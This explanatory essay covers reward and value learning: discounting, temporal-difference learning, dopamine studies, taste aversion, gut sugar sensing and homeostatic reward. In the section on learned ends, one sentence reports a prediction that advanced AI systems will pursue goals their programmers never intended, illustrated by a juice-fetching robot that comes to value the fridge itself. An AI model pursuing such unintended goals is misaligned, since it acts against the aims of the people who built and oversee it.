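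A designer who wants to reward fitness also has to decide what to count. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes three versions of the reward, all giving closer relatives more weight. Suppose an agent has ten genetically identical relatives. The first version counts each distinct set of genes once, so the ten count as one. The second counts every living relative, so they count as ten. The third adds 1 for each birth and subtracts 1 for each death, so an agent earns nothing from a family whose size stays the same, however large it is. An agent might risk its life to save one of the ten under the second version but would have no reason to under the first.

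### What the designer decides in advance

Kanagawa and Doya used simulation because researchers can't watch a reward evolve in real animals over hundreds of generations. In their simulated populations, differences in birth and death were enough to produce a liking for food, even though nobody told the agents that food is good. Populations in the same environment also evolved opposite rewards for movement, so we can't assume that every innate liking is the only one that would have worked.

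However, the formula that Kanagawa and Doya wrote limited which rewards could evolve. Their reward can respond to food and effort but not to hunger, so a meal is as rewarding to a full agent as to a starving one, unlike in real animals. The formula also gives each reward its own inherited number, which a single mutation can change, whereas an animal may first need a receptor that detects a new food before it can start liking it.

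The designer also chooses how the agents learn, and in Batali and Grundy's worlds that choice determined which errors were useful. The false score for situation 14 helped because the learner divided everything into successes and failures. A learner that responded to the size of each score could have used an accurate evaluator instead. So the exact weights and correlations in these studies can't be used as estimates for any real species.

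Abrantes and colleagues propose that, despite these limits, researchers could use simulations by comparing the simulated behaviour with that of real animals, forming a hypothesis about any mismatch, changing the simulation and trying again. A good place to start would be the surprising liking for movement that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation. If this liking mainly helps beginners, then in a simulation where rewards can change with age, the young should evolve a liking for movement and the adults a mild dislike. Young animals should also work harder than adults for a chance to run, which a biologist could test without a simulation.

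## How learned values extend the innate signal through time

In most of the simulated populations, an agent's inherited rewards stayed the same for life. The agent could still learn where to find them, and this learning can be enough to make it accept pain.

Suppose a patient has a painful disease that one treatment would cure. Treatment gives a reward of −10 now and +1 at every later step, because healthy life is mildly pleasant. Refusing treatment gives −2 now and at every later step. Judged on the present step alone, refusing is better, because −2 is greater than −10.

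The discounted return also counts the later steps. A reward of *c* at every step from now on adds up to *c*/(1 − γ), so the two choices are worth

treatment: −10 + γ/(1 − γ)

no treatment: −2/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, treatment is worth −1 and no treatment −20, so the patient accepts. At γ = 0.5, treatment is worth −9 and no treatment −4, so the patient refuses. The choice switches at γ = 8/11, or about 0.73.

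The *value function*, written *V*(*s*), gives the average total of this kind for every situation *s*. An agent that knew this function could choose well by comparing a few values. The agent has to learn these values from its own experience or work them out in advance.

### How a neutral cue acquires value

The value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes after it. For the untreated disease at γ = 0.9, for example, −20 = −2 + 0.9 × (−20). An agent can use this relation to learn at every step, without waiting to see how its whole life turns out. When it moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receives the reward *r*,

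*V*(*s*) becomes *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*. It is positive when events go better than the agent expected and negative when they go worse. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves each time. The rule is called *temporal-difference learning* because it compares estimates made at successive times. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it to work by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s, which extended earlier models of animal learning.

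Suppose the patient needs repeated treatments, and a chime sounds in the waiting room just before each one. The chime is neutral at first. The patient does not yet connect the treatment with feeling better, so whatever follows the treatment has a value of 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

| After visit | Value of the chime | Value of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
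| 4 | −6.2 | −9.4 |
| Many | −9 | −10 |

On the first visit, the chime led to a treatment room that the patient had no reason to dread, so the chime's value did not change. By the second visit, the treatment had a value of −5, and half of that value, after discounting, passed back to the chime, even though the chime itself never hurt.

The patient comes to dread the chime much less if they also learn the value of recovery, even though the treatment hurts just as much. Each healthy step brings a reward of 1 and raises the value of being healthy, which reaches about 9 after 45 steps and approaches 10. The value of the treatment then moves towards −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and the value of the chime towards −0.9.

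A prediction error can occur without any reward at that moment. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a cleaning robot that heads to a dusty room and finds the door locked. The robot was not about to collect any dust, but it now expects to collect less in future. If the hospital permanently cancels our patient's treatment, the patient's estimate falls from −1 to −20, even though the patient is in no more pain than a minute earlier.

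Learning this way can be slow because the simplest form of the update passes information back only one situation per repetition. If ten uneventful steps separated the treatment from the first benefit, the patient would have to undergo the treatment more than ten times before the treatment's learned value reflected any of the benefit. Some versions of the rule pass each error back several steps at once, but they too learn only from what has already happened to the agent.

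### Planning with a model

A patient can work out the value of having their appendix removed beforehand by using a *model*, meaning knowledge of what each action tends to lead to and what reward comes with it. They can't learn that value through repeated trials because the appendix can only be removed once.

Suppose a surgeon says that the treatment for the painful disease works with probability *q*, and that if it fails the disease will go on as before. At γ = 0.9, recovery is worth 10 and continued disease −20, both from the next step, so the treatment is worth

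−10 + 0.9[10*q* − 20(1 − *q*)] = −28 + 27*q*.

This is better than −20 if *q* is above 8/27, or about 30 per cent. A patient who hears that the success rate is 40 per cent can accept the treatment without having had it before.

Animals also gather knowledge of this kind, even without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments by Edward Tolman and others in which animals learned connections between neutral events, or explored freely, and later used what they had learned. The animals would have learned nothing at the time from the temporal-difference update, because the prediction error is zero when there is no reward and none is expected.

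Planning is also difficult because there are so many possible futures. An agent with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 plans to compare. Learned values can shorten the search. In another example from *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a delivery robot that often visits the town hall gradually learns each building's distance from it. To get there, the robot then only has to keep moving to the neighbouring building closest to the town hall. The calculation for the surgeon's patient used the same shortcut, because the number 10 stood for every later day of health.

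The two methods therefore work well together, and an agent can even apply the update to imagined steps. But stored values change slowly. If a road closes, the robot's stored distances stay wrong until it has made enough new journeys, whereas a planner that knows about the closure can allow for it at once.

A planner depends on its model, and some errors in the model last longer than others. A patient who is too hopeful about a treatment will try it and learn how well it works, but one who wrongly believes that it never works will refuse it, and so will never have the experience that would correct the belief. More planning does not help, because every plan relies on the same mistaken belief.

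### Dopamine and the prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys largely matched the prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa put the share at 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons recorded. These neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when such a reward failed to come.

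Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a lamp then comes on with the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp because the food is expected and there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

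In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) let mice smell an odour and then, instead of giving a natural reward, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over training, the odour alone began to trigger dopamine release, and release dipped below baseline when they withheld the stimulation. Both effects were small, at about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. In a second experiment, they activated nucleus accumbens neurons whose activity resembles a learned value. The dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in that activity, roughly as the subtraction in the update requires.

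The most direct challenge comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 pairings on average before they began to lick at the tone, while those that waited ten minutes needed about 9. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, so the extra pairings didn't help the first group learn sooner. Mice learning about electric shocks showed the same pattern.

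With a fixed learning rate α, an animal should learn about the same amount from each pairing of cue and reward, however long the wait between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried a temporal-difference model in which α grew with the time between rewards. It came closer to the results but did not match them. The best fit came from a model in which each reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it. The researchers also found that the dip after a missing reward appeared about 80 missed rewards later than the response to the cue. In the standard account, both come from the same learned value, so they should develop together.

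Dudhabhate and Costa add that the activity of many dopamine neurons does not resemble a prediction error, and that dopamine also helps animals learn about events that involve no reward. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it. Many laboratories have replicated the finding that dopamine resembles the error term, but it is uncertain whether the brain uses this particular rule. Long before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron, researchers had established that animals come to value cues that predict reward.

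### Several discount factors at once

The recordings also give some idea of how steeply dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) taught mice that each of four odours meant water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded nearly as strongly to the odours for longer delays. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second.

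At that rate, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.3 per cent of its full amount. Campbell and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.53, by a different method, though they note that another group estimated about 0.9. Even at 0.9 per second, a reward a minute away counts for only about 0.2 per cent. Someone who accepts an operation to be healthier next year must therefore be relying on something besides these neurons.

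The variety in the neurons' discount factors may help explain why people and other animals usually discount future rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. No single γ can reproduce this pattern, but Masset and colleagues show that a mixture of discount factors can. They did not find that a mouse's neurons predicted how its own licking changed with delay, so the link to behaviour is still a proposal.

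Such a mixture could make our patient procrastinate. Suppose the patient averages the values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. Having the treatment now is worth −5, and never having it is worth −12. Having it one step later is worth −2.9 at γ = 0.9 and −6.5 at γ = 0.5, an average of −4.7, so the patient decides to wait one step. The values are the same at the next step, so the patient puts it off again, and may never have a treatment that is clearly better than none. A patient with γ fixed at 0.9 would have the treatment immediately.

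### When the disease is silent

Now suppose the disease is painless but fatal. Without treatment, the patient gets +1 at each of five steps and then dies. Death counts as 0 because no reward follows it. The treatment is the same as before.

| Discount factor | Treatment | Painful disease, untreated | Silent disease, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9 | −4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −20 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 89 | −200 | 4.9 |

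At γ = 0.9, the patient accepts treatment for the painful disease, which never kills in this example, and refuses it for the silent one, which does. Accepting treatment requires a discount factor above 0.73 for the painful disease and above about 0.935 for the silent one. The painful disease hurts at every step, starting now, while the silent one only takes away pleasant days from the sixth step on, and a patient with γ = 0.9 discounts those days by at least 41 per cent.

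The figure of 89 assumes that a cured patient lives forever, but at γ = 0.99 treatment is still the better choice if it leads to at least 17 healthy steps. A very old patient might not get that many, so refusing could be reasonable.

Patience doesn't help an agent that can't predict what will happen. A patient who feels well and knows nothing of the disease expects +1 at every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). Treatment looks worse by exactly 11 at every discount factor, because it gives −10 instead of +1 for one step and seems to change nothing afterwards. People with undiagnosed high blood pressure are in roughly this position.

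An agent that predicts well and gives the future enough weight can therefore look beyond immediate pain. But it is still adding up innate rewards, and survival itself is not one of them. The patient accepts treatment at γ = 0.99 only because healthy life is pleasant. If healthy life gave a reward of 0 instead of +1, treatment would be worth −10 and an early death 0, so the patient would refuse treatment at any discount factor.

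The sum also leaves out reproduction. If the treatment also made the patient infertile, the numbers in the table would not change, even though infertility could greatly reduce the fitness of someone who had not yet had children. The patient could include this loss in the sum only if some reward, such as the pleasure of looking after a child, depended on being fertile.

Learning can even make such an error worse. The rats that drank saccharin in the maze correctly learned which way to turn for the sweet taste, so they got better at finding a reward that contained no food. Similarly, a person who knows every bakery in town can find sugar more easily than one who doesn't.

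### New ends or only new means

A patient with high blood pressure may start to care about the cuff reading, feeling pleased at 120 and upset at 150, though neither pressure causes any sensation in the body. The patient may have acquired a new aim, or only a new way of pursuing an old one.

The definition of value suggests that value is only a means to reward. *V*(*s*) is a prediction of reward, so if the reward stops coming, the value fades. With α = 0.1, a cue that was worth 10 and now leads to nothing loses a tenth of its value each time it appears. Its value falls below 5 after 7 appearances and below 1 after 22. This fits Singh and colleagues' description of how learned rewards fade. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* uses an Olympic gold medal, which nobody can eat, as an example of something valued as a means. On this account, athletes want one because it brings status, and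 evolution made people want status because it helped them have children. According to the chapter, nobody can simply decide to find something else rewarding.

The argument that learned values create new ends starts from how those values work in practice. In the update, *r* and γ*V*(*s*′) are added together, so a given amount has the same effect on the error whichever term it comes from. A learned value can therefore drive learning in the same way as an innate reward. Ivan Pavlov found that a cue could come to produce a response when he paired it with another cue that already did. When an agent acts on stored values, it picks the option with the highest number. A robot that fetches orange juice comes to value standing beside an open fridge, and that stored value contains no reference to juice. The chapter predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems will pursue goals of this kind that their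 programmers never intended.

The two sides partly mean different things by an end. Learning creates new ends all the time if an end is whatever directs behaviour at the moment of choice. But temporal-difference learning creates none if an end must be something an agent would still pursue after discovering that it leads to no further reward. A planner could give up the pursuit as soon as it made that discovery, as rats can when a food has lost its appeal. Some learned aims may still last a lifetime because the agent never has the experience that would correct them. For example, someone who has avoided dentists since childhood out of fear will not find out that treatment has become less painful.

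The stricter definition makes it hard for anything to count as a new end. Psychologists judged the urge to explore to be innate partly because it did not fade. But if researchers classify every lasting motive as innate and every fading one as a means, they could never identify a learned end. A convincing example would be something that an animal did not want at first, learned to want, and kept wanting long after every reward connected with it had stopped. Even then, researchers would have to rule out an overlooked innate reward.

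The distinction affects which mistakes an agent can correct. If the patient takes so many tablets that low readings come with dizziness and fainting, the readings will lose their appeal, because fainting is unpleasant and the patient valued low readings only for what seemed likely to follow from them. If the tablets instead damaged the kidneys without symptoms, the patient would keep enjoying the low readings.

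## How animals correct the first verdict of taste and pain

If the tablets that damaged the patient's kidneys had caused nausea, the patient would probably have come to dislike them. Nausea is innate, like pain and the pleasure of sweetness, but it depends on what a substance does after the animal swallows it. Such later signals from the gut often track survival better than taste does, and they can change how the animal reacts to the same taste next time.

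### Sweet water and illness

In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia noticed that rats he was exposing to low doses of radiation were drinking less. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that they drank less only in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, and not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Perhaps the plastic gave the water a flavour. When Garcia and his colleagues added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank far less. They had learned to avoid a sweet taste that rats are born liking.

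In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling tested which cues rats connect with illness. Each time a thirsty rat licked a spout, it got a sweet taste, a click and a flash of light. Some rats then got a foot shock, while others got X-rays or a drug that made them ill. Later the researchers tested the taste separately from the click and flash. The shocked rats avoided water that came with the click and flash but not sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the opposite.

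Garcia's group also varied the time between the drink and the illness. Garcia (1981) reports in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion. Green and Rachlin made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable (*Learned taste aversions in rats*). Their rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the spinning came nine hours after the drink.

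Many psychologists at the time believed that an animal could connect any cue it noticed with any consequence that followed within seconds. Garcia's results contradicted both parts of this belief, and several journals rejected the papers. A faint light or a mild illness can't explain the results, because the shocked rats learned about the light and the illness put rats off the taste.

However, the original experiment had no control groups, so it couldn't rule out that shock simply makes rats wary of any light or noise, and illness of any new taste. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade within hours. In 1981 they ruled them out as the explanation by giving every trained rat a shock and an illness, a day apart, and presenting the cue before only one of the two. The rats still connected taste only with illness and light only with shock. Domjan considers this selectivity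 a greater problem for the old laws than the long delay, which psychologists can treat as an exception because nobody has found learning over four to six hours in other situations.

In the wild, illness often comes from food, so a rat that suspects its last meal will often be right. In these experiments, though, the rats learned to avoid saccharin, which was harmless. People make the same mistake. Ilene Bernstein reported in 1978 that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy were less likely to choose it later. An animal that refuses a food also stops getting evidence that the food is safe. The experiments show how rats learn, but they don't measure how often this learning protects wild rats from poison or makes them avoid good food.

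Garcia argues that illness changes how a flavour tastes, rather than only making it a warning. Rats can learn to avoid a flavour that signals a shock, but they gape, retch and rub their chins on the floor when they again taste a flavour that was followed by illness. The new dislike can also spread to faster senses such as sight. Hawks that became ill after eating a black mouse later refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted different from white mice, the hawks retreated at the sight of the next black mouse and ate white ones eagerly.

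### How the brain bridges the delay

Rats and mice can learn to avoid a food after a single illness, even if they ate it hours earlier. The simplest temporal-difference update would need many illnesses to link the two, because it passes value back only one step per repetition. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) investigates how the animals learn from just one.

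In one experiment, mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, received an injection that made them ill. Two days later, mice for which the drink had been new avoided it, but those that had drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water. This bias is sensible because a food the animal has often eaten safely is less likely to have caused the illness than a new one.

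The researchers also recorded from the central amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning about danger. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the recorded neurons, and plain water activated 11 per cent. The neurons that responded to the flavour fell quiet when the mouse stopped drinking, and then the illness made them fire again. Neurons that fired more strongly during the illness also responded more strongly to the flavour two days later. When the researchers destroyed the cells that carry the illness signal to the amygdala, the illness no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well.

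The illness directly reactivates the brain's response to the flavour, much as a reward prompts a look back in the model that best fitted Burke and colleagues' results. The brain therefore does not need to pass the signal back through every minute since the meal. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same pathway releases the chemical acetylcholine both when a mouse tries a new drink and when it later feels ill. Acetylcholine makes neurons in the amygdala more responsive for long enough to help connect the two events.

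### Sugar that mice could not taste

Good effects can also change an animal's reaction to a taste. Garcia's group let rats that lacked thiamine (vitamin B1) drink saccharin and then injected them with the vitamin. The rats drank more saccharin afterwards, and here too a 30-minute delay before the injection made little difference.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, removed the influence of sweetness altogether by using mice that lacked a gene needed to taste it. The mice nevertheless came to prefer sugar water to plain water. Drinking it also released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region that usually responds in this way to pleasant-tasting food. Scientific American describes the control experiment with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice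 did not, so they had not simply kept some ability to taste sweetness.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a later experiment in which sweet-blind mice were offered sugar on one side of a box and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. In the final test, two groups chose the sugar side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Mice without a certain group of neurons in the hypothalamus chose it 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

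Part of the signal comes from the small intestine. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found cells in its lining that respond to both sugar and sweetener and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. The cells release the neurotransmitter glutamate in response to sugar, but a different one in response to the sweetener sucralose. The nerve responds within seconds, though the change in preference takes longer. In an experiment described in *Learning of food preferences*, mice at first drank similar amounts of glucose solution and sweetener, but strongly preferred the glucose within 48 hours.

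The gut does not measure energy directly either. The table compares substances that researchers put straight into the gut. The last is a modified glucose that enters the gut's sensor cells but that the body cannot use as fuel.

| Substance | Provides energy | Do animals learn to prefer a flavour paired with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Fructose | Yes | No |
| Sucralose | No | No |
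| Modified glucose | No | Yes, but much less than with glucose |

The gut fails to detect fructose, which the body can use for energy, and responds to the modified glucose, which it can't use. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, infusing real glucose into the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but infusing the modified version did not. This suggests that a further signal depends on the body using the sugar, which may be why real glucose has the stronger effect. Calories are not the whole explanation, though, because the mice in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories.

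Researchers disagree about how signals from the gut reach the brain when an animal learns to prefer sugar. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing the vagus pathway stopped mice from developing a preference for sugar but left their innate attraction to sweetness intact. In several older experiments, however, animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after researchers cut branches of the vagus nerve. The signals may have more than one route, so an animal could lose one and still learn.

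How far these results apply to people is also uncertain. Buchanan and colleagues found that sugar released glutamate from human gut tissue too, but the tissue came from one donor. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that experiments in rodents do not establish what determines which foods children choose. The rodent experiments also do not show that the animals benefited. A preference for sugar would help a mouse that was short of energy, but a laboratory mouse with a full food tray may only get fatter.

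### Does sweetness ever lose its appeal?

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of sweetness works like the shaping rewards that engineers add to help an agent learn. The animal gets credit as soon as it tastes the food, and the credit cancels out by the time the gut has assessed the meal. The animal therefore learns quickly when taste is a good guide, and the gut's assessment corrects the early value when taste is misleading.

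Dayan simulated three foods: one very sweet but with no nutritional value, one nutritious but not sweet, and one moderate in both. The sweet food became attractive very quickly, but its learned value then fell to zero. The nutritious food gained value slowly and ended with the highest value. The third food's taste matched its nutritional value, so learning was fast and needed no correction.

Nobody had tried this exact experiment when Dayan wrote, but Sheffield and Roby's hungry rats, which kept choosing saccharin, are a problem for the prediction. The normal mice that drank more sucralose than water are less of a problem, because they may not have had sucralose for long enough. The gut probably makes real sugar more appealing without making sweetness itself less so. An animal will then usually choose sugar over sweetener, but may still choose sweetener over water.

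Illness may change the pleasure of a taste more than nourishment does. Dayan reports that learning about nutrients makes a flavour only slightly more pleasant, even when the animal seeks it much more. This asymmetry would make sense if poison is the more urgent danger, but finding it in rats is not evidence that selection produced it for that reason.

### Hungry rats and food they have only eaten when full

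A food's value also depends on the state of the body. In experiments from the early 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats take this into account when they work for food.

Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new kind of food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever again, this time without delivering any food. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry slowed down when full only if they had previously eaten the food while full.

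Balleine and Dickinson found the same pattern with illness. They had rats work for sugar water, then made them ill. The rats kept pressing for it until they tasted it again. The illness had presumably already changed how the sugar would taste, but the rats had to taste it to find out. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*.

Waiting for such an experience could be harmful. A rat that has never been hungry in a place with food might not work hard enough for the food the first time that happens. But the rats in these experiments were in no danger of starving, and nobody recorded whether slow incentive learning reduced their survival or reproduction.

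### A lever that predicted salt

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment in which rats needed no such experience. A metal lever slid into the rat's cage, and a few seconds later a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to keep away from this lever, but they approached and nibbled a different one that came before sugar.

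The researchers then used drugs to make the rats lose sodium. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, much as they did the sugar lever. They had not tasted salt since losing the sodium, and the lever had only ever predicted something disgusting. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty. The rats therefore had no earlier experience of liking salt.

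A rat that had stored only a bad value for the lever would have kept avoiding it. The rats must have remembered something about what the lever predicted, and their new bodily state must have changed how they responded to it. An inherited appetite made salt attractive, rather than anything the rats had learned about sodium.

The contrast with the hungry rats implies that an animal's responses to the same thing can rely on different values, some of them out of date. A cue can attract or repel according to the body's present needs, while a learned action may still depend on what its outcome was worth when the animal last experienced the outcome. This is surprising because pressing a lever to get food looks more like planning than nibbling a piece of metal does, and a planner should adjust quickly to new facts.

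The two experiments also differ in that one used hunger and the other a lack of sodium. A 1968 experiment by Edward Krieckhaus and George Wolf suggests that this matters. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for salty water, then deprived them of sodium and stopped rewarding presses with any liquid. These rats pressed more than rats that had worked for plain water, although they had never needed the salt before. Sodium may therefore be a special case in which even a learned action responds at once to a new need, or the lever may have attracted the rats as Robinson and Berridge's did.

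In either case, approaching the lever did not itself benefit the rats, because they got no salt when they did. In the wild, the same response might lead a sodium-starved animal back to a salt lick it had once found unpleasant, but the experiment did not test whether rats that respond this way live longer or have more offspring.

### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula in which reward depends on the body's needs. They describe the body by a list of quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as its water, glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal level, or *set point*, written *hᵢ*\*. The *drive* *D* measures how far the whole body, *H*, is from its set points:

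*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The numbers *m* and *n* determine how much large shortages count compared with small ones. If eating or drinking something changes the body by *K*, its reward is the reduction in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*).

Suppose *m* is 2 and *n* is 4, and an animal is five units short of water and has no other needs. Its drive is the square of the shortage, or 25. The first one-unit sip lowers the drive to 16, for a reward of 9. The next four sips bring rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A sixth sip would take the animal past its set point and bring a reward of −1.

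Other needs make the water less rewarding. If the animal is also five units short of food, the reward for the first sip drops from 9 to about 5.7. Keramati and Gutkin link this to the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

The formula also gives the right result for salt. A dose of three units is worth −9 to a rat with enough sodium, because it pushes the body three units past the set point, but +9 to a rat that is three units short. The formula doesn't specify how the animal predicts this reward. The rat may only need to remember that the lever predicts salt and recalculate the reward for its current state. But if it instead learns a separate value for each bodily state, as some versions of the theory assume, it has to experience the new state first, like Balleine's hungry rats.

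Maximising this reward also keeps the body close to its set points. If *Dₜ* is the drive at step *t*, the discounted return is

Σ γᵗ(*Dₜ* − *Dₜ*₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, its drive at the start, so as long as γ is below 1, it can raise the return only by lowering the discounted total of its later drives. With no discounting, the rewards would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal could nearly die of thirst on the way without losing any reward, provided it drank enough before the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy, but this follows from their choice to reward *changes* in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would avoid thirst without discounting.

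### Taste without nutrition

An animal can't wait for digestion before it judges a mouthful, so Keramati and Gutkin replace *K* in the reward with an estimate based on taste and smell, while the body still changes by the true *K*. Saccharin is then rewarding because its taste leads the animal to expect sugar. If the animal is five units short of glucose and a sip of saccharin tastes like one unit, the reward is 9, but the shortage stays at five. Every later sip also gives a reward of 9 until something corrects the estimate. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body healthy no longer holds, because it requires estimates that are right on average.

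The theory also predicts that water is not rewarding if the animal cannot taste it. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty birds could peck a key to receive water. Birds that received it in the mouth learned to peck, but birds that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not. Yet when birds received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped.

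This fits the model, but the simplest version does not explain how the sweet-blind mice learned to like sugar, because it sets the estimate to zero for anything the animal does not taste. Other animals also learn to like flavours paired with glucose in the gut. The natural fix is to let gut sensors contribute to the estimate, perhaps more for sugar than for water.

Most of the recent tests have used salt. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated animals approached or avoided salt according to its concentration, and the model also reproduced the effects of infusing fluid into the stomach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in real animals respond differently to the taste of salt when the body is short of sodium, as the theory predicts. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of these neurons,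 did not change the animals' appetite for salt. The dopamine response may therefore reflect the value of salt without causing the animal to seek it.

Even a perfect estimate would connect reward only with the set points. Hamidi and Deacon note that such theories rely on evolution to explain where the set points come from. A set point can also be a bad guide to health. In someone with long-standing hypertension, for example, reflexes keep blood pressure too high. A salmon that stopped on its way upriver to restore its energy would be closer to its set points but might never spawn.

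### When pain is the better outcome

The body's state changes how pleasant touch is, as well as taste. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that people whose bodies were too cold enjoyed heat they would normally find uncomfortable. Pain can change in a similar way when it signals relief, even if the body's state stays the same.

*The Importance of Context* (2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers received moderately painful heat in two situations. When the alternative was harmless warmth, they found the heat unpleasant. When the alternative was much stronger pain, they rated the same heat as slightly pleasant on average. The heat was no safer in the second situation, but the volunteers were comparing it with the stronger pain they might have received.

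Expectation can also make pain worse. In a 2006 experiment by Gregory Berns and colleagues, some people so disliked waiting for an electric shock that they chose a stronger one to have it sooner. If they had cared only about pain, they should have waited for the weaker shock.

Animals' reactions to pain change too. Ivan Pavlov's laboratory repeatedly gave dogs an electric shock shortly before food. The dogs struggled at first, but eventually salivated and turned towards the place where the food would appear. Fruit flies learn from relief. In 2004 Hiromu Tanimoto and colleagues found that flies avoided a smell that had come before a shock but approached one that had come just after it. Neither experiment measured what the animals felt. A dog that salivates may still be in pain, and may want the food more than it wants to escape.

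In 2013 Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues tested whether a promised benefit makes pain easier to bear. They cut off the blood supply to volunteers' arms with a tourniquet, which becomes very painful, and asked them to endure it for as long as they could. Volunteers told that the procedure would be good for their muscles lasted longer than those told only that it would hurt. The difference disappeared when the researchers used drugs to block both the brain's own opioids and its cannabinoids. This suggests that the promise affected the body's control of pain, and not only the volunteers' desire to please the researchers.

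A change of this kind could help someone accept a painful treatment without having to care more about the future. If knowing that the treatment works raised its reward from −10 to −6, the patient with the painful disease would accept it at any discount factor above about 0.57, instead of 0.73.

But the volunteers with the tourniquet endured more pain because of what they had been told, and would have endured just as much if it had been false. The experiment measured how long they held out, not whether their muscles benefited. A runner who believes a sore tendon is getting stronger may likewise keep running until it tears.

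## How an agent can learn about death without dying

An agent can learn from its own mistakes only if it survives them. For example, a runner who tears a tendon can train more gently the following year, and a rat that falls ill after drinking saccharin can avoid it next time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most theories of machine learning avoid this problem by assuming either that every mistake is recoverable or that someone resets the agent after each failure. With resets, a simulated car can crash thousands of times and still learn to drive. An agent that has only one life and learns only by trying things can't tell which untried actions would kill it.

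### Death as the end of reward

In reinforcement learning, death is usually the point where rewards stop, so it counts as 0, as it did for the patient with the silent disease. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on what the agent would otherwise receive.

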